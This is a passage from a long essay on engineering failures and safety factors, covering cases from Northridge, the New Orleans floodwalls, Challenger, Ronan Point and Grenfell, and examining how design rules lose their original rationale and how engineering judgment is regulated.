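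The Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles on 17 January 1994 broke joints in more than a hundred steel buildings, including some that were thirty years old and some still under construction. None collapsed, and many looked almost undamaged, so inspectors found the cracks only after removing ceilings and fireproofing. The cracks usually began at the weld of the bottom flange. According to FEMA 350, the Federal Emergency Management Agency's 2000 design guidelines, some joints fractured while the frames were still essentially elastic, before the yielding that was supposed to protect them.

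The agency paid for a research programme by SAC, a joint venture of engineering and research organisations in California. Laboratories built joints to the old detail with beams 30 and 36 inches deep, and most of them fractured after little or no yielding. In 1996, Roeder and Foutch reviewed decades of tests and found that joints with deeper beams could bend less before breaking. Investigators also blamed brittle weld metal, steel strips left under the welds that acted as notches, and beams that were stronger than specified and so put more force on the joint. The code's publishers withdrew the prescription in September 1994 and required evidence from tests instead.

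### Why years of use did not reveal the limits

The safety factor covered much of the error in the concrete rule. For a slab with equal dead and live loads, the load factors of 1.2 and 1.6 average 1.4. ACI's resistance factor for shear is 0.75, so the slab's calculated strength is 1.4 ÷ 0.75 = 1.87 times the expected load. The large Toronto beams made with ordinary concrete and 10 mm stone reached about 0.6 of their calculated strength. A slab with the same shortfall would have a true factor of 1.87 × 0.6, or about 1.1. Most slabs also never receive their full design load. The slab would stand for decades, and its owners would have no reason to suspect that nearly all its margin was missing.

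Inspection would not have helped much. The 4 m strip had deflected by only about 1/2,000 of its span when it reached its highest load, which is too little for anyone to notice in a building. Collins and colleagues conclude that engineers would find it very difficult to tell when a large member is close to a shear failure. When structures did fail, engineers could reasonably blame locked joints or rotten concrete without questioning the rule.

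A long record of use was little evidence of how steel joints would perform in an earthquake, because ordinary weather and traffic never make the beams yield. Only a strong earthquake does, and few modern steel frames had been through one. After the Northridge earthquake, engineers found similar fractures in a few buildings shaken by California earthquakes in 1989 and 1992, where nobody had looked behind the fireproofing at the time.

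### Whether a stated range would have prevented the misuse

If the 1963 clause had recorded the depths of its test beams, an engineer designing a slab ten times thicker would have seen the extrapolation without knowing Kani's work. Some designers allowed for the size effect without such a warning. The engineers of the 73-storey Wilshire Grand Center in Los Angeles did so for its 5.4 m thick foundation slab before ACI required it. Engineers who know only the code are the most likely to benefit from a stated range.

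But the profession as a whole had the information. Kani published in 1967, and Collins and Kuchma (1999), in *How Safe Are Our Large, Lightly Reinforced Concrete Beams, Slabs, and Footings?*, warned that ACI's procedures could be very unconservative for such members. In 1994 the Canadian building code adopted a method that accounts for size. ACI did not do so until 2019, 52 years after Kani's publication. Steel designers had much less warning, because Engelhardt and Husain published their doubts about the welded joint in December 1993, a month before the earthquake. A note about test sizes would not have settled the committee's dispute over whether stirrup requirements already covered the danger.

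A range also covers only the variables that someone thought to record. Engelhardt and Husain's beams were no deeper than those in the Berkeley tests, but several of their joints still broke early. Limiting beam depth to 24 inches would have kept the deepest beams out of Californian frames, but it would not have kept out brittle weld metal.

A range is more useful when it is binding and comes with a procedure for cases outside it. AISC's current standard for earthquake-resistant joints, for example, lists maximum beam sizes for each approved type of joint, and a designer who wants to qualify another must test a beam at least 90% as deep and 75% as heavy per foot as the real one. For concrete, the code already defined a minimum quantity of stirrups, which would have been an adequate fallback long before anyone agreed on a theory. The other end of the Toronto strip had roughly that quantity,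 though more widely spaced than ACI allows, and carried 3.15 times the load, partly because the span on that side was shorter. A clause requiring minimum stirrups in any slab deeper than the test beams would have required some extra steel and labour, but it would have guarded against the hazard even without an explanation for it.

The 2019 rule also has an unstated range. Collins and colleagues report that only 4% of shear tests have used members with an effective depth over 39 inches. Their strip was the deepest member tested when they wrote, and the foundation in Los Angeles is about a third thicker.

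## Failure inquiries and surveys of many failures

The tests in Toronto and California showed that a rule can fail outside its tested range. Failure inquiries can show how a competent organisation comes to use a rule there, because investigators can read the design files and question the designers as well as examine the wreckage. Inquiries into the New Orleans floodwalls, the space shuttle *Challenger* and the Ronan Point tower block each found engineers or managers relying on a number when some part of the reasoning behind it was missing.

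### The New Orleans floodwalls

Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans on 29 August 2005. The Independent Levee Investigation Team's *Findings and Recommendations* (2006) gives an official count of 1,293 deaths in the city and southern Louisiana. The team of engineers, funded by the National Science Foundation, attributes nearly half of the disaster's deaths to three breaches along two drainage canals. The canals had I-walls, rows of interlocking steel sheet piles driven into the top of an earth levee and capped with concrete. At the 17th Street Canal, the wall failed when the water was still about five feet below its top.

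The designers had required a safety factor of 1.30 against the levee sliding sideways in a storm surge. In its *Summary of Engineering Lessons* (2006), the team traces this value to the mid-twentieth century, when engineers chose it for levees that protected farmland. The designers had lost sight of that intended use, and nobody raised the number when the same kind of levee was used to protect a city. A chance of failure that is tolerable for a field of crops may be far too high for a neighbourhood below sea level. The team estimates that American engineers make major dams about a thousand times more reliable than the New Orleans system was.

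The summary cites no document for the farmland origin and says only that the factor had "evolved from tradition". The size of the factor alone can't explain the breaches either. A factor of 1.30 leaves no margin if the soil is 23% weaker than the designer assumed (1 ÷ 1.30 = 0.77), and the designers overestimated the soil's strength in several ways. They measured soil strength under the middle of the levee, where the weight above compresses the soil, and applied the result to the weaker soil at the edges. At 17th Street they also missed a slippery layer of clayey silt no more than a few inches thick. A factor of 1.5 would have left more room for such errors, though perhaps not enough.

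A separate factor of 1.5 governed the depth of the steel piles. Jackson (1988), in *E-99 Sheet Pile Wall Field Load Test Report*, explains that the US Army Corps of Engineers kept its method conservative to allow for "uncertainties in sheet pile and soil behavior". The Corps planned to build more than $100 million worth of I-walls and wanted to know whether shorter piles would be enough. In 1985 it built a 200-foot test wall on soft clay near Morgan City, Louisiana. The usual rule required piles 44 feet deep, but the engineers drove these only 23 feet. They held water against the wall for about eight weeks.

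The wall stood, but it moved more and more as the water rose. At four points along its length, the greatest depths of water and the movements at the top were:

| Test pile | Greatest depth of water | Movement at the top |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8.3 ft | 8 in. |
| B | 8.1 ft | 6 in. |
| C | 7.8 ft | 4 in. |
| D | 7.8 ft | 4 in. |

Half a foot more water coincided with twice the movement, although differences in the soil may account for some of that. Once the water was more than six feet deep, the wall no longer sprang back fully. Jackson wrote that failure "may have been imminent" as the water approached and passed eight feet. But the wall had performed well at seven feet, where its calculated safety factor was only 1.0, so he inferred that the calculation underestimated its strength. He concluded that a safety factor of 1.5 was too conservative for this wall and that 1.2 should be adequate.

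Jackson also warned that the test wall stood at the foot of a levee, whereas most New Orleans floodwalls stood on the crest. The Corps had commissioned a computer model to study the difference. But Rogers, Kemp and colleagues (2015) report in *Interaction between the US Army Corps of Engineers and the Orleans Levee* that in December 1987, six months before the date on Jackson's report, the Corps's regional headquarters had issued new guidance based on the test. They write that the Corps concluded that piles needed to go down only 17 feet instead of 31 to 46, which saved about $100 million.

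The designers overlooked the crack that can open between the steel and the soil on the canal side as water pushes an I-wall away from the canal. Water fills the crack and presses on the buried part of the wall too. At the bottom of a 17-foot crack under 8 feet of water, the pressure is 62.4 × 25 = 1,560 pounds per square foot. Soft clay can partly hold itself up, so near the surface it pressed on the steel much less than the water does. The crack also separates the wall from half of the levee that was supposed to help hold it in place.

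The investigation team writes that the test "clearly showed" that such a gap was likely. Jackson's text doesn't mention one. Rogers and colleagues, two of whom had helped lead the investigation team, attribute this to a plastic sheet that hid the gap. The Corps had draped it over the canal side of the wall to stop leaks. If they are right, the Corps misread the test without knowing that it had missed the gap. Outside reviewers might have asked about the sheet, but the Corps had disbanded its research station's board of geotechnical consultants in 1978 to save money.

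Jackson's report did give "uncertainties" as the reason for the factor of 1.5, but that word is too vague for an engineer to know when the uncertainties have gone. The test measured the movement of the wall and the stress in the steel, and the Corps reduced its requirement as though those had been the main unknowns. The part of the margin that the Corps removed might have helped against the gap.

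The Corps also treated the water level that Congress had told it to design for as an upper limit, believing that it couldn't pay for anything useful only above that level. In other parts of the city, water poured over the walls and dug trenches behind them until they fell. The team estimated that concrete pads would have prevented much of this for less than 5% of the cost of a section.

### *Challenger* and the factor of three

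The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and after earlier flights engineers had found rings that the gas had partly eroded. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. Because a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, officials said the seal had a safety factor of three.

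The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, rejected this reasoning. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* compares the seal to a bridge designed to carry three times its expected load. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed. The bridge has no safety factor at all, even though it is still standing.

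A safety factor is a ratio of loads, but the officials calculated theirs by dividing the damage that would cause failure by the damage they had seen. The designers had intended the rings not to erode at all. Once people had forgotten this part of the rationale, they mistook erosion, which was evidence of a fault, for a measurement of safety.

The ratio could be meaningful for a part designed to wear away, such as a heat shield that chars during re-entry, if engineers knew how much erosion to expect and how widely it varies. They knew neither for the O-rings. The rings eroded on some flights and not on others, and nobody could rule out three times as much erosion on the next flight.

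Officials had a mathematical model of the erosion, which they had adjusted to agree with the flight data. It assumed that the depth rose with the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the rubber, a value found by fitting a line to measurements on a similar material. Feynman pointed out that some of those measurements were twice as high as the line, which alone could mean erosion of two-thirds of the radius instead of one-third. If the jet of gas then did 50% more damage, the erosion would reach the full radius. A ring could also fail with less erosion, because gas had sometimes leaked past rings with little or none.

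According to Epstein, the Air Corps also drew on successful flights when it chose a safety factor of 1.5 for aircraft, but its aeroplanes were coming back undamaged, while the shuttle's seals were coming back damaged. A long series of flights without damage is some evidence of a margin, but repeated unexplained damage is evidence that the designers have misunderstood the part.

Feynman also found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one. By the end of the programme in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

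### Ronan Point

On 16 May 1968, a tenant on the eighteenth floor of Ronan Point, a 22-storey council block in east London, lit her cooker to boil a kettle and ignited gas that had leaked from a faulty connection. The explosion blew out the walls of her flat. *Ronan Point 50 years on* (Birch, 2018) reports that four tenants died when one corner of the tower collapsed. The building had no frame, and its factory-made concrete wall panels carried the floors. When an outside panel fell away, the floors above it lost their support, and their weight brought down the floors below.

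The public inquiry also concluded that wind, though it did not cause the collapse, could have caused one like it. According to UNC Charlotte, the engineers had designed the tower for a 63 mph wind, but at a height of 200 feet a 105 mph wind was likely about once every 60 years, within the building's expected life. Wind pressure rises with the square of wind speed, so if the two speeds were measured in the same way, the stronger wind would push (105 ÷ 63)² = 2.8 times as hard. A tower with a safety factor of 2 against the design wind would then have a factor of only 0.7 against the stronger one.

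The low wind speed came from a 1952 code. The National Physical Laboratory had published evidence of higher winds in 1963, but the code's committee had not updated the code. The 1952 figure was based on what engineers then knew and on the buildings they then put up, few of which were close to 200 feet tall. A designer in the 1960s could not tell from the number alone that either had changed. Hansard (1968), the record of debates in Parliament, shows that the Building Research Station issued practical rules for estimating wind pressure within weeks of the inquiry's report.

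During the hearings on the collapse, the trade magazine Building (1968) reported agreement that Britain had no code of practice for industrialised buildings. Designers had relied on a general code for reinforced concrete, which its committee wrote mainly for beams and columns cast on site. In those structures, steel bars usually run through the joints and tie the parts together, so if one column goes, the neighbouring beams may be able to carry its load. The committee therefore had little reason to discuss how to connect factory-made panels to each other, and an engineer could follow the code and still produce a tower with weak joints.

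According to Building's *What went wrong and why*, the inquiry found that most structural engineers working on tall system-built blocks had not considered progressive collapse, in which one local failure sets off a chain of others. The inquiry recommended enough steel to make the joints continuous, and walls arranged so that the load would have another path if one part failed. A larger safety factor on each panel's ability to carry weight would have helped much less, because the blast pushed the panel sideways off its seat.

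Ronan Point therefore fits the idea of a forgotten reason only loosely. The reason for the wind speed had gone out of date, which someone could have discovered in 1963. For progressive collapse, the concrete code's rules assumed a well-connected structure. Its engineers had left this assumption unstated rather than forgotten it, because it had been true of almost everything they built. Britain added a requirement against disproportionate collapse to its building regulations in 1970.

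### The Brooklyn Bridge

In all three inquiries, a margin was too small or missing. The Brooklyn Bridge is the best-known case of a large margin covering a problem that the designer had not considered. John Roebling gave the bridge's four main cables a safety factor of 6. He died in 1869, before construction began, and his son Washington took over as chief engineer.

In 1878 the engineers of the Brooklyn Bridge discovered that their wire supplier, J. Lloyd Haigh, was cheating them. Inspectors approved good wire at his works, but on the way to the bridge his men swapped it for wire the inspectors had rejected. By the time the engineers found out, workers had spun a lot of the rejected wire into the cables and could not take it out. Washington Roebling estimated that the cables still had a safety factor of about 5, and he made Haigh supply roughly 150 additional wires for each. Each cable had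 more than 5,000 wires, so this added only about 3%, and most of the protection came from the original safety factor. The bridge opened in 1883 and still carries traffic.

The engineers tested the wire because they knew it might be bad, but they did not foresee that someone would switch it after the test. Zipay and colleagues take a strict view of what a safety factor covers, under which fraud was a matter for inspectors. But the inspectors had failed, and the extra steel was there whatever its intended purpose. Doorn and Hansson consider safety factors indispensable for dangers like Haigh's scheme, to which nobody could have assigned a meaningful probability.

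The case is weaker evidence for very large factors than it first appears. A fall from 6 to 5 is a loss of one-sixth, which would reduce a factor of 2 to 1.67, so a bridge with much lighter cables would probably also have survived. The factor of 6 was more useful because nobody knew exactly how much bad wire was in the cables. Roebling could badly misjudge the amount and still be right to leave the cables in place.

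### What surveys of failures have found

Individual cases can illustrate either side of the argument, so several researchers have sorted large numbers of failures by cause. In 1976 Matousek and Schneider, at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich, published an analysis of about 800 cases of structural damage. They attributed roughly three-quarters of the cases, and most of the cost, to human error. Most of the others came from risks that the people in charge had knowingly accepted.

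The largest group of errors, about a third, involved ignorance, carelessness or neglect. About a quarter involved insufficient knowledge, and one in seven or eight came from underestimating some influence on the structure. Only a few per cent involved something nobody could have known at the time. Matousek also estimated that the next person to handle the work could have caught about a third of the errors by reading it carefully, and that additional checks could have caught more than half.

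Walker used different categories in his 1981 British study of 120 building failures. He attributed a little over 40% of the failures to a poor understanding of the loads or of how the structure would behave, and only about 10% to random variation in loads, materials and workmanship. A calculated failure probability mainly covers this random variation.

These figures support Thorburn and MacArthur, who thought that gross errors endangered the public more than slightly wrong partial factors. But random variation causes few collapses partly because existing safety factors are large enough to absorb it, so its low share doesn't mean that engineers could safely cut the factors. If committees halved them, weak steel and heavy loads would cause more failures.

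We can learn less about lost reasons from the surveys, because none of them had a category for these. Suppose an engineer in the 1970s designed a very thick concrete slab with a shear formula based on small beams, and it collapsed. One surveyor might call this insufficient knowledge, since Kani had published his tests in 1967. Another might call it negligence, or blame the code's committee. A third, who also hadn't heard of Kani, might say that nobody could have known. Between a quarter and a half of failures fall into categories that could include a forgotten rationale, but those categories also include failures where engineers ignored a reason printed in front of them.

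### Failures every thirty years

In 1977 Sibly and Walker compared major bridge failures and noticed that they came at intervals of about 30 years. Each involved a different type of bridge:

| Year | Bridge | Type | Years since the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | Iron girder | – |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Iron truss | 32 |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Steel cantilever | 28 |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension | 33 |
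| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | 30 |

Their explanation was that the first engineers to use a new type of bridge are cautious and know which problems they have left unsolved. When the early bridges succeed, later engineers make them longer and lighter. Eventually an effect that was too small to matter in the early bridges becomes large enough to destroy a later one. One generation of designers replaces another in roughly thirty years, so the people who remembered the original limits may have retired by then.

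The American engineer Henry Petroski extended the pattern in the 1990s and suggested that another major failure might occur around 2000. He thought cable-stayed bridges, in which straight cables run directly from the towers to the deck, were a likely candidate because their spans were growing rapidly. No famous collapse of a large cable-stayed bridge followed in those years. However, London's Millennium Bridge, a shallow suspension footbridge, swayed so much under its opening crowds in June 2000 that its owners closed it two days later. Nobody was seriously hurt, and engineers fixed it with dampers. Petroski did not define a major failure or say how close to 2000 it had to be, so people can disagree about whether the Millennium Bridge fulfilled his forecast.

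The pattern rests on only five dates, but the four intervals between them are similar, ranging from 28 to 33 years. If failures occurred at random and these five were the only ones, the chance that the longest interval would exceed the shortest by no more than 18%, as it does here, would be about 1 in 2,400. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, provided that whoever chose the list did so without looking at the dates.

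Sibly and Walker knew the dates of the failures they chose, and they had many others to choose from. Their sequence omits a suspension bridge at Angers, France, that fell in 1850 and killed more than 200 soldiers, a railway truss at Ashtabula, Ohio, that collapsed in 1876, and the Silver Bridge between Ohio and West Virginia, which collapsed in 1967. Suppose that a notable bridge failure happens at random in one year out of six, and that a historian starts from 1847 and accepts any interval from 28 to 33 years. Six years would then qualify for the next failure, and on average one of them would have a failure. The same is true at every later step. On average, the historian would therefore find one complete sequence of five from that starting date alone, even though nothing connects the failures.

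Sibly and Walker could reply that they were looking only for cases in which a leading type of bridge failed in a way its designers had overlooked, which would exclude failures from corrosion or poor maintenance. That restriction is reasonable, but applying it takes judgment, and they applied it after the events. The Tay Bridge, which is on their list, fits the restriction poorly because investigators blamed bad castings and poor upkeep as well as the failure to allow for wind.

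Their account of how designers become overconfident is more convincing than the 30-year interval and doesn't depend on that interval. Tacoma Narrows is the clearest example. John Roebling knew that wind could destroy a suspension bridge, so he gave his bridges stiff decks and extra diagonal cables. By the 1930s designers could better calculate the effect of steady loads, and they used those calculations to justify much more slender decks. The deck at Tacoma twisted itself apart in a wind of about 40 mph. The stiffness in Roebling's bridges had protected against a hazard that the newer calculations left out. The welded steel joints that broke at Northridge in 1994 followed a similar course in about 24 years, and the concrete shear rule took much longer, so the time from first success to failure varies widely.

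### What inquiries and surveys leave out

Investigators start from a failure and work backwards. Suppose that they study 100 collapses and find that engineers had forgotten the reason for an important rule in 60 of them. Whether forgetting is dangerous depends on a number that they don't have, the share of sound structures designed by people who had also forgotten:

| Share of sound structures with a forgotten reason | What the 60 in 100 would mean |
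|---|---|
| 20% | Forgetting goes with about six times the risk of collapse |
| 60% | Forgetting makes no difference |
| 80% | Forgetting goes with less than half the risk |

The last row isn't absurd. The rules that engineers follow without question might be the oldest and most conservative ones.

Inquiries occasionally lead to a search of similar structures, which is the closest this evidence comes to comparing failures with survivors. The Ronan Point inquiry concluded that a considerable number of other system-built blocks were probably also liable to progressive collapse. Those blocks had been designed without the same rule that Ronan Point lacked, but they were still standing. In New Orleans, the I-walls on the Orleans Avenue Canal held, although similar ones failed on the other two canals. This comparison is flawed because builders had never finished the wall at one end of the Orleans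 Avenue Canal, so water ran out through the opening and relieved the pressure on the rest.

Hindsight also makes some warnings look clearer than they were. The Independent Levee Investigation Team's *Organized for Failure* (2006) quotes an account that a construction company told the Corps in 1993 that the ground at 17th Street was too weak for the wall. But the company was in a contract dispute with the Corps, and contractors often complain about soil. To judge how seriously the Corps should have taken the warning, someone would have to count similar complaints about walls that never failed.

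Even a thorough inquiry can get the history wrong. In eight months, the New Orleans team examined more than 2,800 documents and held more than 220 interviews. Yet it wrote that the Corps had run its wall test after Congress ordered higher canal walls. The test took place in 1985, and the legislation dates from the early 1990s. The team also reported that local officials had prevented the Corps from building safer floodgates. Rogers and colleagues withdrew that conclusion nine years later, after reading local levee board minutes that the team had not had. They found that the Corps had recommended higher walls at 17th Street and had preferred gates on the other two canals because gates were cheaper. One of their co-authors belonged to Levees.org, a group that campaigns to hold the Corps responsible for the flooding, but anyone can check the minutes and the dates.

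Investigators can disagree about physical causes too. At the Lower Ninth Ward, the Corps's task force concluded that water pouring over the wall had scoured away the soil behind one section. The independent team thought that water seeping underneath had weakened the ground. The first explanation points to the missing concrete pads and the second to piles that were too short, so they would lead to different conclusions about which rule had outlived its reason.

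Failure inquiries and surveys miss the largest group of cases, in which a structure was designed under a half-understood rule but didn't fail because the rule happened to leave enough margin. The one-third increase for wind may have been such a rule.

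## Clauses that defer to engineering judgment, and how good that judgment is

The designers of Ronan Point followed a concrete code that had little guidance on joining factory-made panels. No committee can foresee every structure, so most codes require a qualified person to use judgment in cases the rules don't cover. Besides technical skill, that person needs to know what a rule was for in order to extend it to a new case or replace it with something equivalent.

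### Who decides, and who is answerable

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) adopted its boiler code in 1914. In the foreword to *Recommended Guidelines for the Care of Power Boilers* (2023), one volume of the current edition, ASME calls the code "not a handbook" and no substitute for education, experience and engineering judgment. It defines engineering judgment as the technical judgment of knowledgeable engineers experienced in applying the code. Engineers may use their judgment on anything the code doesn't address, but their judgments must be consistent with "Code philosophy" and may never overrule a mandatory requirement or a specific prohibition.

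The code leaves much to engineers' judgment. ASME acknowledges that most of its rules don't account for how likely a particular fluid is to damage a vessel in service, or how serious the consequences would be. The designer is responsible for complying with the rules, and engineers who use computer programs are responsible for every assumption built into those programs. Only ASME's committees can officially interpret the code. But the foreword doesn't define "Code philosophy", and according to a footnote, the foreword itself isn't part of the standard.

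Highway bridge designers have more freedom. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) publishes the national rules for them, the *LRFD Bridge Design Specifications* (2020). It describes these rules as minimum requirements, "not intended to supplant proper training or the exercise of judgment by the Designer". The designer or the bridge's owner can require more than the minimum. Where the rules use the word "may", a designer can also use a different criterion if it is documented, verified and approved.

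The engineers who write these rules work for the departments that own many of the bridges. According to the foreword to AASHTO's *LRFD Bridge Design Specifications* (1998), the chief bridge engineers of the state highway departments wrote the first national standard, published in 1931, because their departments designed, built and maintained most American bridges. A state engineer who wants to know the reason for a clause can therefore ask colleagues who voted on it. A consultant working for the state may find that harder. AASHTO warns that its commentary is not a complete history of the provisions. California's transport department, Caltrans, makes users of its *Bridge Design Practice* responsible for applying both the specifications and engineering judgment.

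American building codes usually leave these judgments to a local official. Under the International Code Council's *2024 International Building Code* (2023), building officials may interpret the requirements but not waive them. They may approve an unlisted material or method if the code doesn't specifically prohibit it. The clauses, which the International Code Council's *2024 IFC/IBC Code Change Proposal* (2023) reprints in order to amend, require the official to find that the alternative complies with the intent of the code and is at least equivalent to what the code prescribes in quality, strength, effectiveness, durability and safety. An official who refuses must give the reasons in writing.

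Any tests must be large enough to predict how the finished construction will perform, and the building official can require an independent review. WABO's *2024 IBC Update*, a training handout for building officials, adds that the official must also approve the test procedure where no recognised test standard exists. The American concrete rule of 1963 would have had trouble meeting the requirement on test size for a slab several feet thick, because it came from tests on much shallower beams. Law and Beever complained that British regulators demanded more proof of engineered designs than of inherited numbers, and the American clause has the same imbalance.

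Responsibility for these judgments is harder to assign. The Code Council disclaims liability for the use of its codes, and a separate clause protects officials who act in good faith from personal liability. But the official can require a registered professional to prepare and stamp the design, which at least identifies someone responsible for it.

Europe's structural standards, the Eurocodes, are governed by EN 1990, which assumes that "appropriately qualified and experienced personnel" choose the structural system and design the structure. Each country decides what qualifications they need. A designer may replace a detailed rule with another method after showing that the alternative agrees with the relevant principles and gives at least equivalent safety, serviceability and durability. A designer who does this can't claim that the design fully complies with the standard.

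| Code | Who decides | On what evidence | Who is answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASME boiler code | The engineer, where the code has no rule | Experience and "Code philosophy" | The designer |
| AASHTO bridge specifications | The designer, with approval for other criteria | Documented and verified criteria | In California, the user |
| International Building Code | The building official | Tests, reports and sometimes peer review | The professional who stamps the design, if the official requires a stamp |
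| EN 1990 | The designer, within national rules | A demonstration that safety is equivalent | Whoever national law holds liable |

Officials find it hard to judge whether an alternative is equivalent to a rule without knowing the reason for the rule. Suppose a designer offers sprinklers and 45 minutes of fire resistance in place of the required 60. If the hour is meant to let people escape, the sprinklers may well make up for the lost 15 minutes. If the building is meant to survive until its contents have burned, the official also has to consider a fire in which the sprinklers fail. The Eurocodes help somewhat by stating and labeling their principles, but a general principle rarely explains why a particular number was chosen.

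### Peck's complaint

In his 1980 lecture *Where Has All the Judgment Gone?*, the American foundation engineer Ralph Peck argued that codes and regulations were crowding out the engineering judgment these clauses depend on.

An engineer who follows a clause can point to it if something goes wrong, but one who departs from it has to justify that to an owner, an official or possibly a court. Reviewers can also check compliance faster than they can check whether a design is sensible. After years of working under these incentives, an engineer may have had little practice in asking whether a rule suits the job.

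This is a particular problem in Peck's own field, because the ground is different at every site and no code committee has examined it. The designers of the 17th Street floodwall in New Orleans calculated the safety factor of 1.30 that their rules required, but they missed a weak layer a few inches thick. An engineer who meets the required ratio still has to look for such layers and consider what else the borings might have missed.

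Ellifritt's survey, in which many steel designers didn't know the reason for the one-third stress increase, also fits Peck's account. It doesn't show a decline, though, because nobody asked designers in 1930 the same question, and they might not have known the reason either.

Codes themselves rest partly on engineering judgment, so the two aren't opposites. Caltrans' *Bridge Design Specifications* (2024) gives older safety factors for structural steel of 1.82 in tension and 2.12 in compression, and attributes the size of such factors mainly to past experience and engineering judgment. A designer who uses 1.82 is relying on the judgment of earlier engineers. Those engineers probably had more relevant experience with ordinary steel members than any one designer has today, but an engineer who has examined a site with unusual soil is likely to know more about it than they did. Peck's argument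 is therefore much stronger for foundations and new kinds of structure than for routine beams.

### Opinions in place of fire tests

British rules on cladding show the risks of leaving more to judgment. The law in England required only that a building's external walls adequately resist the spread of fire. For buildings over 18 m, Approved Document B let designers either use materials that met limits on combustibility or meet performance criteria "using full scale test data". In the full-scale test, a laboratory builds a section of wall several metres high and lights a fire at its base to simulate flames coming out of a window.

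A full-scale test is slow and expensive, and it covers only one arrangement of panels, insulation and cavity barriers. Manufacturers and builders wanted to change the details without repeating the test. The industry turned to the desktop study, or assessment in lieu of a test, in which a specialist used results from other walls to judge whether a proposed wall would have passed. The Building Control Alliance, an industry group, recognised this method in guidance in 2014.

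The idea is reasonable, since a fire engineer may be able to predict confidently how a wall that passed with one thickness of non-combustible insulation would perform with slightly more. But a cladding fire depends on how the parts act together. A different panel can change how much heat enters the cavity, and a different cavity width can change how fast flames rise through it. The assessor was extending results beyond their tested range, usually for a paying client, and outsiders often had no access to the report.

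Ewen recounts in *Before Grenfell* that the Grenfell Tower fire of 14 June 2017 began in a fridge-freezer on the fourth floor, ignited the new cladding and spread up the east face within 15 minutes. The builders had chosen cladding panels with plastic cores over zinc panels with a fire-retardant core, which saved the council almost £300,000. In government tests after the fire, the cladding materials, which should have resisted fire for 40 minutes, failed within nine.

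Nobody tested Grenfell Tower's new walls or commissioned a desktop study of them, and a provisional opinion took the place of both. Exova, the project's fire consultant, wrote in 2013 that the refurbishment would have "no adverse effect" on the spread of fire over the outside of the building, and that a later version of its report would confirm this. No later version followed, and Exova had not established what the cladding would be made of.

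The fire nonetheless drew attention to desktop studies on other buildings. Judith Hackitt, who led a government review of building regulations, recommended in December 2017 that ministers significantly restrict them. The government kept them but revised its guidance from January 2019. Assessors were no longer to use an assessment to avoid a necessary test, and they needed enough relevant test evidence and the appropriate expertise. Ministers also banned most combustible materials from the external walls of new blocks of flats over 18 m. Designers of these blocks now have much less to judge, and a specialist's favourable opinion can't make a banned panel acceptable.

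The Grenfell Tower inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, accused the manufacturers of the cladding panels and insulation of "systematic dishonesty". Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, had passed a full-scale fire test in 2014 with the help of fire-resisting boards that it did not mention in its marketing. An assessor who relied on the published result would have reached the wrong conclusion even with sound judgment.

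The inquiry also found that anyone in Britain could practise as a fire engineer, whatever their qualifications. It recommended that the law protect the title and that an independent body regulate the profession. Its comments on BS 9414, a newer British standard for applying the results of cladding tests to other walls, are especially relevant to Peck's argument. The inquiry feared that the standard would encourage people to extend results too readily, and wanted the government to make clear that the standard was no substitute for an assessment by a qualified fire engineer. It also called for new test methods that would give these engineers the information they need.

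On this evidence, the British system's main fault was that it accepted opinions without ensuring that the people giving them were competent or their evidence sound. The American building code at least requires the applicant's evidence and the official's decision to be kept on file. That would help someone trace a bad approval afterwards, but it would not have exposed Celotex's boards.

### Tests of engineers' predictions

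An inquiry examines judgment only where something has gone wrong. A prediction exercise gives several engineers the same information and compares their answers with each other and, ideally, with a measured result.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the best-known exercise in the 1970s. The state had abandoned a motorway north of Boston after starting to build its embankment on soft clay. MIT's engineers planned to add soil to part of the embankment until the clay underneath gave way. First, they gave leading geotechnical engineers data on the soil and on how the ground had already moved, and asked them to predict how much added height would cause the failure.

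In *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions*, Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976) analysed seven internationally known engineers' predictions of how many feet of added fill would make an embankment fail. Each engineer gave a best estimate and a range that was supposed to be just wide enough to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. The embankment failed after about 19 feet of fill was added, and none of the seven ranges contained that height.

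If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and made independent errors, the chance of seven misses would have been (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128. Their errors were probably not independent, because they all used the same soil data and had learned much the same theory. If the data misrepresented the clay's strength, they could all have missed for the same reason. Seven misses on one embankment are therefore weaker evidence of overconfidence than seven misses on seven embankments would be. But allowing for misleading data should have led the engineers to give wider ranges.

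These engineers might still have designed safe embankments, because a designer deliberately aims low and adds a safety factor. Someone who overestimated the failure height by 40% but used a factor of 1.5 would still have a true factor of about 1.07 (1.5 ÷ 1.4). The danger comes when engineers use their own confidence to set the margin, as a reliability analyst does when adding scatter for doubts about a formula. The MIT exercise suggests that even eminent engineers may choose too small a margin.

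The seven engineers had no code to follow. They were leaders in Peck's own field and were using their judgment, as he wanted engineers to do, so his criticism that codes displace judgment doesn't apply to them.

Later contests have given similar results. Australian researchers studied a soft-clay test site at Ballina, New South Wales, in unusual detail. They loaded a concrete footing about 1.8 m square until the soil failed, and invited engineers from universities and industry to predict the outcome for a symposium in 2016. Doherty, Gourvenec and Gaone (2018) reported in *Insights from a Shallow Foundation Load-Settlement Prediction Exercise* that dozens of predictions varied widely, both for the load at failure and for how far the footing would sink before then. A small footing on a well-studied site is a much simpler problem than most real foundations. Even with better soil data, engineers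 evidently still have to decide which measurements to believe and which strength to put into the formula.

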